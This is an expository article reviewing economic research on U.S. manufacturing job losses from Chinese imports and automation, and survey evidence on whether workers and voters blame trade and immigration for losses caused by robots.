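The places that later faced the most Chinese competition had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that imports caused the later losses. The national totals are less certain, because comparing places shows how much worse the exposed ones did than the others, but not whether cheaper parts or new exports created jobs elsewhere. Autor and colleagues thought such gains were unlikely to offset the losses fully, because the United States was importing far more from China than it sold there. They also could not rule out that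 automation had weakened labour-intensive industries in all rich countries and so allowed imports to grow.

Economists had expected displaced workers to move or find other jobs fairly quickly. Instead, people mostly stayed where they were, and unemployment and disability claims rose. Autor, Dorn and Hanson concluded in *The China Shock* that China's rise challenged much of what economists believed about how workers adjust to trade. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), they found that the places most exposed to Chinese imports still had lower employment and incomes in 2019, nine years after the import surge levelled off.

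The main study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2012), first appeared as a working paper in May 2012. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with union links, had estimated in 2008 that the United States had lost 2.3 million jobs to trade with China since 2001. It counted the workers who would have made the imported goods. Many economists gave this estimate little weight because the method assumes that Americans would otherwise have made those goods.

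### Productivity or trade?

A study by Daron Acemoglu and four co-authors, including Autor, Dorn and Hanson, compared industries instead of places. NBER's summary, *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* (2014), reports that factory employment fell from 17.2 million in 1999 to 11.4 million in 2011, and that the study estimated Chinese imports directly caused about 10 percent of the fall, or some 580,000 jobs. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Rodrik and Di Tella, 2019) puts the share at nearly 20 percent at most when indirect effects are included, such as lost orders at the suppliers of shrinking factories. Including jobs outside manufacturing, Acemoglu's team estimated that Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million jobs.

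The 10 and 20 percent figures are much lower than the earlier 26 and 55 percent, partly because they are shares of a larger loss. The cautious estimate of 982,000 jobs is 26 percent of the decline between 2000 and 2007, but 17 percent of the 5.8 million jobs lost between 1999 and 2011, a period that includes the deep recession of 2007–09. The two methods therefore give fairly similar job counts.

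Economists disagree about what caused the rest. Rodrik and Di Tella hold that technology and changes in domestic demand matter much more than imports, even within manufacturing. Economists who emphasize technology usually cite official figures showing that factories produced more with fewer workers. In 2015 Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj of Ball State University calculated how many workers factories would have needed in 2010 if productivity had not risen since 2000. They attributed 88 percent of the job losses to productivity growth.

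Susan Houseman, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, replied in 2018 that most of the measured growth in American manufacturing output in this period came from one industry, computers and electronics. When computers become more powerful, statisticians count the improvement as more output, even if the factory ships the same number of machines. The industry makes up little more than a tenth of American manufacturing, but without it factory output barely grew.

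A hypothetical economy shows how much difference this can make. It starts with 100 factory workers, ten of whom make computers. Over a decade, computers become four times as powerful, and imports take some sales from the other factories.

| | Computers | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, before and after | 10 → 40 | 90 → 80 | 100 → 120 |
| Workers, before and after | 10 → 10 | 90 → 80 | 100 → 90 |
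| Output per worker, before and after | 1 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1.33 |

At the old productivity, producing 120 units would take 120 workers, but the economy has only 90. Hicks and Devaraj's method would therefore attribute the whole decline in employment to productivity, even though all ten jobs were lost to imports and none to machines.

Houseman also pointed out that output per worker can rise without automation. If import competition closes the most labour-intensive factories, average output per worker rises. Firms that replace their own parts with cheap foreign ones can also look more productive than they are.

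Her argument removes much of the evidence that automation caused the decline, but it doesn't show that imports caused it. The recession that began in 2007 accounts for many of the later losses. Autor and his co-authors also found that factory employment fell faster in places with more routine jobs, which computers can most easily take over, even after allowing for imports. Nobody has a settled figure for the remainder, so it would be wrong to treat public anger at trade in these years as a clear case of blaming trade for losses that automation caused. The claim that trade caused most of the losses is not well supported either.

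### Trade was bad for other people's jobs

Many Americans were suspicious of trade before Chinese imports surged. Ross Perot won 19 percent of the vote for president in 1992 after warning of a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went to Mexico. In polls by the Wall Street Journal and NBC News, the share of Americans who thought free-trade agreements had hurt the country rose from 32 percent in 1999 to 46 percent in 2007 and 53 percent in 2010. Gallup asked whether foreign trade was more an opportunity or a threat to the economy, and the share choosing "threat" rose from just over a third in 2000 to about half in 2005 and 52 percent in 2008. By 2016 it had fallen back to about a third, although trade was a major issue in that year's election. Concern therefore rose as job losses mounted, but by Gallup's measure it had faded by the time economists agreed that the losses were serious.

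Few workers expected to lose their own jobs to offshoring. Since 2003 Gallup has asked workers whether they worry about several things happening to them personally in the near future, including "that your company will move jobs to countries overseas". The table shows selected years from the full series in Gallup (2023).

| Percent of workers worried | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 | 2011 | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
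|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company will move jobs overseas | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Being laid off | 19 | 15 | 14 | 31 | 30 | 19 | 15 | 20 |

The first figure stayed between 7 and 13 percent in all 19 surveys. Each survey reached only about 500 workers, so most of the movement could be chance. Fear of layoffs more than doubled in the recession, so workers' answers did respond to events, but they evidently did not think their employers were about to send the work abroad.

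One worker in ten is a fairly large share, given that only about a fifth of American jobs had tasks that someone could do from another country. Gallup asked only people with jobs, so the results leave out workers whose plants had already closed. Workers who feared that Chinese competitors would bankrupt their firm could also truthfully answer no. The flat series is therefore good evidence that few workers expected their jobs to be offshored, but weak evidence about fear of imports. Gallup did not ask workers about losing their jobs to technology until 2017.

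### Why people opposed offshoring

In 2007 Mansfield and Mutz surveyed 2,085 Americans who were working or temporarily unemployed. Almost two-thirds consistently opposed outsourcing and fewer than 2 percent consistently supported it, but respondents disagreed about what counted as outsourcing. About 90 percent called it outsourcing when a car company used a foreign call centre, and over 40 percent did when a foreign company built a plant in the United States.

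Opposition to outsourcing was no stronger among people whose jobs were easier to move abroad, people in industries with heavy import competition, or the unemployed. Attitudes towards other groups and countries predicted opposition much better. It was stronger among people who thought American culture superior, wanted the country to stay out of world affairs, or rated their own racial group above others. The predicted chance of consistently opposing outsourcing was over 50 percent higher for people with the most ethnocentric views than for those with the least, although this difference was only marginally significant.

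In a second survey in 2009, Mansfield and Mutz tested whether national pride was a cause. Nearly 2,000 people read a statement that either praised American traditions of hard work and honesty or criticized a system that rewarded greed. Some then answered questions that used the word "outsourcing", while others answered questions that only described the practice. The patriotic statement reduced support for outsourcing only when the questions used the word.

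This experiment shows that national feeling can affect answers about outsourcing, at least briefly. The finding that self-interest doesn't matter is less certain. The survey sorted jobs into only 28 broad categories, so it may have missed differences in risk. Its measure of which jobs could move was also a poor guide to which ones did. Autor and his co-authors found that a similar index did not predict where factory employment fell. People can also oppose offshoring for economic reasons unrelated to their own jobs, such as concern for a neighbouring town.

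Respondents distinguished between the effects on themselves and on the country. In 2007, 25 percent said outsourcing had hurt them or their families, and 8 percent said it had helped. *Policy Understanding of Economic Globalization* (Mutz and Mansfield, 2013) reports that many people who felt unaffected were convinced that everyone else had suffered badly. It attributes this mostly to campaign speeches and the news, where trade stories were almost always about lost jobs. Factory closures make headlines, but few people know when exports create a job. Only 34 percent of the public knew that economists think free trade is good for the economy.

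Public hostility to trade is a poor measure of the damage imports do, because it also rises when something else is costing jobs, as it did in the recession that began in 2007. Under 5 percent of respondents to a January 2008 poll named trade when asked who or what would deserve most of the blame for a recession. But Mansfield, Mutz and Brackbill (2016), in *Effects of the Great Recession on American Attitudes Toward Trade*, questioned the same 923 people in 2007 and 2009 and found that they had become more hostile to trade. People who had lost jobs in import-competing industries turned against it, but most of the change came from people who feared that trade would hurt them in future, although it had not yet done so.

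### Adjustment assistance and tariffs

The extra benefits that laid-off car workers claimed in 1980 came from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which also offered retraining. President Kennedy's Trade Expansion Act of 1962 had created the programme to make tariff cuts easier to accept. At first, workers had to show that a tariff cut was the major cause of their job loss, and the government approved no petitions until 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974. In 2002, as part of a deal that gave President Bush more power to negotiate trade agreements, Congress extended eligibility to workers at suppliers and some whose plants had moved abroad. It added service workers in 2009, five years after the dispute over call centres, and let the programme lapse in 2022.

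Most of the public money that reached places hit by Chinese imports came from programmes other than adjustment assistance. Autor and his co-authors estimated that disability payments per person rose by more than thirty times as much, in dollars, as adjustment assistance did. People could claim disability benefits without proving that imports had caused their job loss, and most recipients kept them until retirement or death. The benefits supported people who might have worked again but did little to help them return to work.

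In March 2018 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminium. From July he added tariffs that eventually covered about two-thirds of imports from China. By then imports were displacing workers more slowly, and tariffs could not easily bring back factories that had closed a decade before. In 2019 the Federal Reserve economists Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce found that the tariffs had reduced factory employment on balance, because more expensive imported parts and foreign retaliation outweighed the protection. A 2024 study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck found no clear job gains in the places the tariffs protected.

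### Dates for offshoring and Chinese imports

These dates refer to jobs lost to trade, not to displacement by technology.

| Event | Chinese imports | Offshoring of services |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses start | 1990s, faster after 2000 | about 2000 |
| Affected workers recognize it | by 2000 | by 2004 |
| Wider public recognizes it | 2004 to 2008 | 2004 |
| Experts measure it | 2012 | 2004, large layoffs only |
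| Policy begins | 2002 and 2018 | 2009 |

The date for factory workers is the year their unions campaigned against permanent low tariffs on Chinese goods, though the unions were partly predicting job losses. The date range for the wider public is uncertain because pollsters asked about trade in general, which many people would also have blamed for job losses in the early 1990s. By these dates, the public recognized job losses from imports four to eight years before economists did. There is no comparable date for factory automation because pollsters rarely asked about it during these years.

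## Industrial robots and the blame placed on trade and immigration, 2016 to 2022

In 2017, economists got their first good estimates of how robots had affected American jobs, five years after the first convincing estimates for Chinese imports. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles. American employers added about one for every thousand workers between 1993 and 2007, and the car industry bought more of them than any other.

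Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared commuting zones, much as Autor and his co-authors had done for imports, to see whether employment fell more where industries were adopting robots fastest. *You have been terminated*, an article on taxing robots, gives their early results for 1990 to 2007. Each extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The United States had about 200 million people of working age, so one more robot per thousand workers would have eliminated roughly 360,000 to 680,000 jobs. The version they published in 2020 puts the employment effect near the bottom of the earlier range.

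Even the higher figure is less than half the 1.53 million factory jobs that Autor and his co-authors cautiously attributed to Chinese imports in the same period. But robots are only one kind of automation, and these estimates leave out office software and most other factory machinery.

Other researchers found smaller losses or none. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. Wolfgang Dauth and his co-authors found that robots eliminated factory jobs in Germany but that local growth in business services offset the losses, as *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports. German factories mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young people, which meant that few of the people affected could have known they had missed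 out on a job because of a robot.

Some studies of individual firms found that employment grew after the firms bought robots. These studies are weak evidence about the whole economy, because a firm with robots can grow by taking customers from firms without them, whose workers then lose their jobs.

Automation can harm individual workers even when total employment does not fall. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2019) followed Dutch workers whose employers made large investments in automation between 2000 and 2016. These workers became more likely to leave their firms, and over five years they lost earnings worth 11 percent of one year's pay.

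### Did workers at risk from automation blame foreigners?

In 2016 Donald Trump won the American presidency after promising to bring back factory jobs by restricting trade and immigration. In *Misattributed blame*, Wu (2021) tested whether workers whose jobs were at risk from automation were especially likely to support such restrictions. The data came from the 2016 American National Election Study, which interviewed people nationwide before and after the election.

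Surveys usually sort jobs into categories too broad to match with estimates of automation risk. Wu read respondents' descriptions of their work and assigned each to a detailed occupation in the government's classification. For example, Wu coded "server, wait tables" as waiter. A special education teacher could fit four occupations, so Wu averaged the four risk scores. Wu could code all but 49 of the 2,701 people who described a current job.

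The risk scores came from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. With machine-learning researchers, they had judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations. An algorithm then used those judgments to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of several hundred others. Court clerks scored much higher than fashion designers, whose work requires creativity. A second measure was how automated each occupation already was, according to people who did the job or knew it well.

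Wu had three hypotheses: workers in riskier occupations would be more hostile to immigration, to free-trade agreements and to offshoring. The method, ordered logistic regression, estimates how much a characteristic changes the odds of a more hostile answer:

odds ratio = exp(coefficient × difference in automation risk)

The controls included education, income, party, ethnocentrism, import competition in the worker's industry, the local immigrant population and how easily the job could move abroad.

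| More hostile answer | Coefficient before these controls | Coefficient with controls | Odds ratio, lowest to highest risk | Coefficient for jobs sheltered from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce immigration | 0.82 | 0.46 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
| Oppose trade agreements | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.38 | 0.35 |
| Discourage offshoring | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.20 (not significant) | 1.22 | 0.55 |

If half of the workers in the safest occupations wanted less immigration, an odds ratio of 1.58 would mean that about 61 percent of otherwise similar workers in the riskiest occupations did too. The same calculation for trade gives 58 percent. These are moderate effects, and they compare the safest occupations with the riskiest, while most pairs of workers differ much less in risk. Moving from strong Democrat to strong Republican, six steps on the usual seven-point scale, had about four times as large an effect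 on views of immigration as moving from the safest occupations to the riskiest.

The data support the first two hypotheses but not the third. Opinion on offshoring varied too little to reveal much, since 70 percent of respondents already wanted the government to discourage it and only 4 percent wanted it encouraged.

Workers at risk from automation might oppose trade because imports threaten them too. Wu therefore repeated the analysis for people such as teachers, firefighters and waiters, who face little foreign competition. The link between automation risk and opposition to trade was at least as strong among them (last column of the table).

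Workers in already highly automated occupations were, if anything, more favourable to trade than other workers. Wu suggests that they had kept their jobs through automation and perhaps gained from it. Among people who were unemployed or had left the labour force, those from more automated occupations were more hostile to both trade and immigration. That fits the theory, but Wu had no measure of the import competition they had faced, and some of them may have blamed imports because they had lost their jobs to imports.

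### The country's most important problem

The election study also asked people to name the most important problem facing the United States. Only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

The answers to the open question are good evidence that automation had very low salience in 2016. *Public Opinion on U.S. Trade Policy*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, points out that open questions can reveal what is on people's minds. But the answers don't show how many people thought machines were taking jobs. Trade was not a high priority for most people either, according to Guisinger's *Trade Policy is Back in the News* (2021), so the count for automation means little without a count for trade to compare it with.

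Automation seemed much more important to people when pollsters raised it. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith 2016) reports the results of a Pew Research Center survey of 2,001 adults in June and July 2015. Sixty-five percent thought robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work now done by humans within 50 years. Yet 80 percent of workers thought their own job or occupation would still exist in its current form.

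If workers answered the first question like everyone else, at least 45 percent of them held both views. Both views can be true, because machines could do "much" human work while most occupations survived. The 50-year horizon also makes the question a poor measure of worry, since most of the workers would have retired by then.

Pew's questions about present worries are more useful. For each reason someone might lose their current job, the table shows the share of 1,100 workers who were at least somewhat concerned about it.

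| Reason | Percent concerned |
|---|---|
| Employer is poorly managed | 26 |
| Industry is shrinking | 22 |
| Someone will do the job for less money | 20 |
| Can't keep up with the technical skills | 13 |
| Employer uses machines or software instead | 11 |

Nearly twice as many people worried about cheaper human workers as about machines. Among manual workers, 17 percent worried about machines, compared with 5 percent of others, so people whose jobs robots could most easily take were more aware of the risk. Some of those who worried about a shrinking industry may also have been describing automation without naming it.

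Axios' *Americans just don't fear robots* (2017) reported a similar gap in a later Pew survey. Smith told Axios that "for many people, this isn't real until it actually happens to them". In a German labour ministry survey, only 13 percent of employees thought a machine was likely to replace them, according to *Debating the Future of Work*. The article also cites an estimate that 12 percent of German jobs were at risk, so the workers' optimism may have been justified.

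After studying attitudes to offshoring with Edward Mansfield, Diana Mutz examined beliefs about causes more directly in *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss* (2021). The paper used two experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, to study the effects of attributing lost factory jobs to trade or to automation. A later review by Gregorio Buzzelli cites it as evidence that people overestimate how many layoffs globalization causes and overlook the effects of automation. Whether people were mistaken depends on how many factory jobs automation eliminated, which economists were still disputing.

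### Fear of migrants in six countries

Buzzelli (2023), in *Automation, Globalization and the (Mis)perception of Risks*, looked for the same pattern in Europe, using a November 2020 survey in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The main analysis covered more than 16,000 people with jobs. Respondents rated on a ten-point scale how worried they were, for themselves or their country, about each of technological change, globalization and migration.

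Buzzelli measured automation by how fast robots were spreading in a region's industries and by how routine a person's occupation was. The table shows how many points each characteristic added to each kind of worry after adjusting for age, education, politics and other differences. The first two rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

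| Characteristic | Technological change | Globalization | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| More robots in the region | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.20* |
| More routine occupation | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18* |
| Industry competes with Chinese imports | 0.29* | 0.35* | 0.18 |
| Feels insecure in job | 1.10* | 0.96* | 0.57* |

People more exposed to automation were more worried about migrants but no more worried about technology. Buzzelli takes this as evidence that they misidentified the threat. But the effects are small. Placing oneself on the far right rather than the left added 3.6 points to worry about migration, about 18 times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in robots did.

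The last row, however, makes it hard to argue that workers who feared for their jobs were generally overlooking technology. They were more worried than other workers about all three developments, and the difference was nearly twice as large for technology as for migration. Buzzelli included job insecurity only as a control, and anxious people may simply worry about everything.

Automation might also make people compete with migrants for low-paid work, which would make their fear of migrants reasonable. Buzzelli tested this by comparing economically vulnerable groups with others, found no significant effect of robots among people with low incomes or little education, and concluded that competition was an unlikely explanation. That conclusion is too strong for low-income workers, because the estimated effect among them was 0.56 points, more than four times that among better-paid workers, and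 the sample was too small to distinguish either from zero. The result for education is more convincing, because the effect appeared only among better-educated workers.

Buzzelli prefers an explanation based on status. Routine office and factory jobs once offered a path into the middle class, and people stuck in declining occupations may resent groups they see as below them. The survey did not measure lost status, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

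### Robots and votes

If automation made people hostile to foreigners, nationalist politicians should have gained votes where automation was spreading. Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen tested this in 2018 by comparing robot adoption in American commuting zones with the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote from 2012 to 2016. Trump gained more in zones more exposed to robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots had not increased in the preceding years.

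Trump won those three states by less than one percentage point each and by fewer than 80,000 votes in total. Almost anything that moved a few votes could have decided the election, so the calculation is compatible with robots having only a small effect. Comparing places also can't show who changed their vote. The people who switched to Trump in a car-making district may not have worked in a car factory, and car workers had also faced competition from Japan and Mexico for decades.

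Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job may not reflect their exposure to automation, because automation may already have pushed them out of a better one. A former machinist who now drives a van, for example, would appear unaffected by robots. The researchers therefore used personal characteristics to estimate which jobs each voter would probably have held before robots spread. They calculated exposure from these estimates, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. More exposed voters were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to immigrants and exposure to globalization. Wu cites another study that linked automation risk to radical-right voting in 11 western European countries.

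Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023) found that turnout in American federal elections from 2000 to 2016 fell in counties more exposed to robots, but not in those more exposed to imports, although both reduced incomes by a similar amount. Their survey experiment suggests that people viewed the government's ability to deal with automation differently from its ability to deal with imports. If so, some voters may have said little about automation because they thought complaining was pointless.

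### Why trade and immigration attract the blame

Plant closures are easier to notice than gradual job losses through attrition. In November 2018, General Motors announced that it would stop production at several North American plants. *Framing Layoffs* (Brutger and Guisinger 2021) describes how newspapers covered unions' reactions and contrasted the closures with Trump's promises to save factory jobs. The plants employed a few thousand people each, while American employers eliminated 6.9 million jobs in a single quarter, not counting the jobs they created. Automation rarely produces such an event. Buzzelli cites research showing that routine occupations shrink mainly because more older workers leave than younger ones enter.

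Foreigners are also easier to blame than machines. Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc argue in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects* that offshoring provokes more anger than automation because an identifiable group of outsiders gains from it. Automation also benefits some groups, including shareholders and engineers, but voters don't usually see them as foreign rivals.

Politicians have reasons to encourage the public to blame trade rather than automation. A tariff is a simple remedy that a president can announce, while few politicians want to promise less efficient factories. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted at least 528 tweets in which Trump used the words "trade" or "tariff" and only 29 that mentioned automation, robots or technology. The count exaggerates the difference somewhat, because presidents set tariffs and "trade" has other meanings. Clinton acknowledged automation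 in 2016, but her campaign website mentioned it only six times.

Guisinger found that most Americans had no strong views on how trade affected them personally, and that their views on how it affected others could change fairly easily. But steelworkers were already petitioning against imports in 1977, so politicians did not invent the complaint. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* argues that successful campaigns fit what voters already believe.

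One candidate, Andrew Yang, tried to make automation the main issue when he sought the Democratic nomination for the 2020 election. He said that automation had eliminated four million factory jobs and proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. He attracted a devoted following but won no delegates. His figure implies that automation eliminated most of the factory jobs lost after 2000. Given the weaknesses in the productivity data, that may be as large an error as blaming trade for nearly all of them.

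The last explanation is that people like technology and often think it keeps their employer competitive, as many factory workers did in the 1980s. Wu found that workers at greater risk from automation were no more likely than other workers to oppose government spending on science and technology. This is a crude test, because people can support medical research and still object to a robot at work.

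### How strong is the case for misattribution?

The studies by Wu and Buzzelli show that exposure to automation is associated with hostility to foreigners. Neither included a question about why jobs had disappeared. People may want less immigration because of housing, crime or culture, and may vote for a nationalist party because of its leader or tax policy, so their policy preferences and votes are weak evidence of what they think caused the job losses.

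Routine jobs can often be moved abroad too, so it is hard to attribute the fears of workers who hold them to automation alone. Wu's analysis of teachers, waiters and other workers sheltered from trade largely deals with this problem for attitudes toward trade, although a waiter might oppose trade because imports closed the factory where the restaurant's customers worked. The analysis helps much less with attitudes toward immigration, because many immigrants work in American restaurants and a waiter who worries about them may be thinking of actual competitors.

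The risk scores are also rough. Frey and Osborne classed 47 percent of American jobs as high-risk, far above the German estimate of 12 percent. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that specialists in robotics and AI considered fewer occupations at risk than the 70 original judgments implied. The common alternative, a score for how routine an occupation is, correlated only weakly (0.17) with how automated the occupation already was.

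A more basic problem with using such scores to detect misattribution is that they predict future automation. Waiters scored 0.94, but almost no restaurant had replaced its waiters with machines by 2016, so a waiter who did not blame automation that year was right. Wu's results may show that people in insecure, low-paid occupations dislike globalization, whether or not machines had replaced any workers.

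Whether people appear to have noticed automation also depends on what they are asked. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that most Americans and Germans they surveyed saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment, while a quarter worried about their own prospects. Most people probably accepted that machines could take jobs but seldom thought about it.

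It therefore seems likely that some workers blamed trade or immigration for job losses that automation had caused, especially workers whose occupations had already shrunk because of software or machines. Nobody has shown how many did. The American public as a whole was probably correct to say that imports had eliminated more jobs than robots had.

### Dates for industrial robots

| Event | United States | Germany |
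|---|---|---|
| Displacement starts | by the early 1990s | by the mid-1990s |
| Affected workers recognize it | no clear date | no clear date |
| Wider public recognizes it | by 2022, if asked directly | by 2022, if asked directly |
| Experts measure it | 2017 | 2017 |
| Policy begins | none by 2022 | 2019 |

The start dates are the first years for which researchers could measure robot adoption well, though car factories had some robots earlier. Pew's 2015 survey gives no date for recognition by affected workers, because its questions were about jobs they might lose, not jobs already lost. The date for the public comes from the first version of the study by Arntz and colleagues. That date is doubtful because they asked about digital technology as well as robots, and "threat" may refer to the future.

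Germany has a law that subsidizes training for employees whose work technology could take over. The United States imposed tariffs in 2018 but passed no comparable law for workers displaced by robots. Economists took about 25 years to measure the displacement in either country. By then, some German factories had been hiring fewer young people for most of a generation.

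## What people want when told that technology took the jobs

Some workers may blame trade or immigration for jobs lost to automation. If they learned the real cause, they might lose interest in tariffs and want retraining, benefits or limits on automation instead. Researchers have tested this in survey experiments since 2018. When people read about job losses at a particular factory, what they want from the government depends on the cause they are given. General information about automation has done little to change their views on trade or immigration.

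### One closure, six explanations

In mid-2018 Rodrik and Di Tella recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They dropped the fastest tenth of respondents and those who admitted to not paying attention. The remaining 5,685 were, on average, younger and better educated than the population. Each read a short news article about a garment plant. In six versions the plant was about to close, putting 900 jobs at risk, and the cause of the closure differed between versions. In all six, an employee warned that many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to accept lower pay. A control group read about changes at the same plant with no mention of job losses.

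Everyone then chose one of three government responses: do nothing, give financial assistance to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports. The table shows the percentage who chose to restrict imports. The last two columns exclude people who only leaned towards a candidate in the 2016 election.

| Cause in the article | Everyone | Clinton supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
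| No job losses (control) | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| Bad management | 12 | 5 | 22 |
| Automation | 16 | 8 | 25 |
| Lower consumer demand | 17 | 9 | 29 |
| Production moves to France | 25 | 14 | 45 |
| Production moves to Cambodia | 31 | 16 | 56 |
| Same, with a sentence on labour abuses | 30 | 19 | 50 |

Half as many people wanted to restrict imports when the article blamed automation as when it said production was moving to Cambodia. The difference was largest among Trump supporters, at 31 percentage points. Changing "Cambodia" to "France" reduced support by 6 points, although the plant lost the same number of jobs in both versions.

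Financial assistance was the most popular response overall, and 68 percent of the control group chose it. The articles about automation raised that share by only about 3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The articles about production moving abroad lowered it, because many people switched to import restrictions.

Telling people that automation took the jobs also made them somewhat more likely than the control group to want import restrictions, even though a tariff does not stop a factory from buying machines. The survey did not offer limits on automation as an answer, so import restrictions were the only option for anyone who wanted to save the jobs and not just compensate the workers.

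The wording of the articles may also have exaggerated the difference between responses to automation and trade. In the automation version, the company moved production to its other plants in the United States, while in the trade versions the work left the country, so people who cared about American jobs in general had a better reason to want tariffs. The article about bad management also mentioned investment in automation, so it does not isolate management as a cause. Rodrik and Di Tella suggest that people who read it were reluctant to restrict imports because doing so would also help the managers who had failed.

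### General information about automation

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran three studies on whether learning about automation changes Americans' views on trade and immigration. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that in all three, people kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater risk to jobs. The Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, quotes Zhang's conclusion that raising awareness of automation "did not decrease opposition to globalization". Raising awareness also did not increase support for preparing workers for new technology.

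Zhang's participants do seem to have absorbed the information. Ladreit (2022) reports in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* that people who learned about their own chances of losing a job to automation changed their view of the threat to American jobs but not their views on redistribution, immigration or trade.

These results are compatible with those of Rodrik and Di Tella. Readers had no opinion about an invented garment plant before reading the article, so the article could determine why they thought it was closing. Most people already have some opinion about trade, and learning that automation takes jobs gives them no reason to think that imports do not, so they can worry about both.

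Ladreit tested a more precise version of the question with 2,977 American adults in August and September 2022, using a sample that matched the population on age, sex, race, income, education and region. Everyone read that a food manufacturer was laying off 20 percent of its workers. The control group did not learn why, while a second group read that machines would replace the workers. A third group read the same text as the second after learning that the World Bank ranked the American government among the most effective in the world. This design separates the effect of naming automation from the effect of reading about layoffs.

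Participants then rated six policies, which Ladreit combined into three indices. The table shows the effect of naming automation, in standard deviations.

| Policies | Effect of naming automation |
|---|---|
| Retraining and financial assistance | 0.00 |
| Taxes on firms and regulation of firms | 0.03 |
| Tariffs and limits on immigration | −0.03 |

None of these effects is statistically significant, and the study was large enough that any fall in support for tariffs and immigration limits is unlikely to exceed about 0.12 standard deviations. Support for helping the workers could not have risen very far, since about three-quarters of people already favoured retraining and financial assistance when they did not know the cause.

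Reading about automation made people more pessimistic about technology's effect on American jobs in general, but not on their own. About 36 percent of the control group agreed that firms are justified in replacing people with machines that do better work at lower cost, and the share was 4 points higher among people who read about automation. Ladreit concludes that people ask for little because they feel safe themselves and do not consider automation especially unfair.

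The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that people are less likely to support nationalist policies once they know that automation is the cause. This claim rests on a small subgroup, people who said a robot had once displaced them. In the control group, they were 0.41 standard deviations more supportive of tariffs and immigration limits than other participants. In the group that read about automation, the gap was 0.20. The first gap is statistically significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. In the third group the gap was 0.05, and the difference from the control group comes closer to significance.

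These people said that a robot had taken their job, so they had apparently identified the cause of their own loss correctly. If they still wanted tariffs and less immigration, it was probably not because they blamed foreigners for that loss. They may have assumed that the layoffs in the article had a foreign cause, or wanted those policies for other reasons.

### Benefits, tariffs or limits on machines

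Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, argue that voters might treat trade and automation differently even if they understood both perfectly. They attribute this to economic nationalism, by which they mean wanting the country to be self-sufficient and to export more than it imports. Tariffs and limits on automation both protect workers, but tariffs also reduce imports, while limits on automation may hurt an industry in which the United States leads. They therefore expect nationalists to want tariffs when jobs move abroad and benefits for the unemployed when American machines take the jobs. If the machines come from foreign firms, they expect nationalists to be more willing to limit them.

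To test this, Chaudoin and Mangini surveyed 3,154 American adults in September and October 2020. Everyone read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. One of four causes followed: technology from American firms, technology from European and Asian firms, a move to another American state, or a move abroad. Participants rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting a company's ability to replace workers with automation. Chaudoin and Mangini then calculated the share of each person's total rating that went to each policy:

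share for tariffs = rating of tariffs ÷ (rating of tariffs + rating of benefits + rating of automation limits)

Someone who rated benefits at 80, tariffs at 60 and automation limits at 60 would have a tariff share of 30 percent. The table shows the average shares for October, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Cause of the layoffs | Benefits | Tariffs | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
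| American technology | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
| Foreign technology | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Move to another state | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Move abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

Most of the differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small. The share for benefits was 3.1 points higher when American technology took the jobs than when the jobs moved abroad. The tariff share was 1.5 points lower, a marginally significant difference. People also wanted more government action overall when the jobs moved abroad. Their three ratings added up to about 192 out of 300, compared with about 180 when American technology took the jobs.

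Chaudoin and Mangini argue that ignorance cannot explain these differences, since everyone had read a clear account of the cause. But many people did not retain it. They read the cause again in a short summary, and at the end of the survey they had to pick it from a list of four. Only 63 percent chose correctly, although 97 percent remembered the industry. If those who did not know guessed at random, only about half knew the answer. Some of the others may have remembered automation but forgotten whose technology it was.

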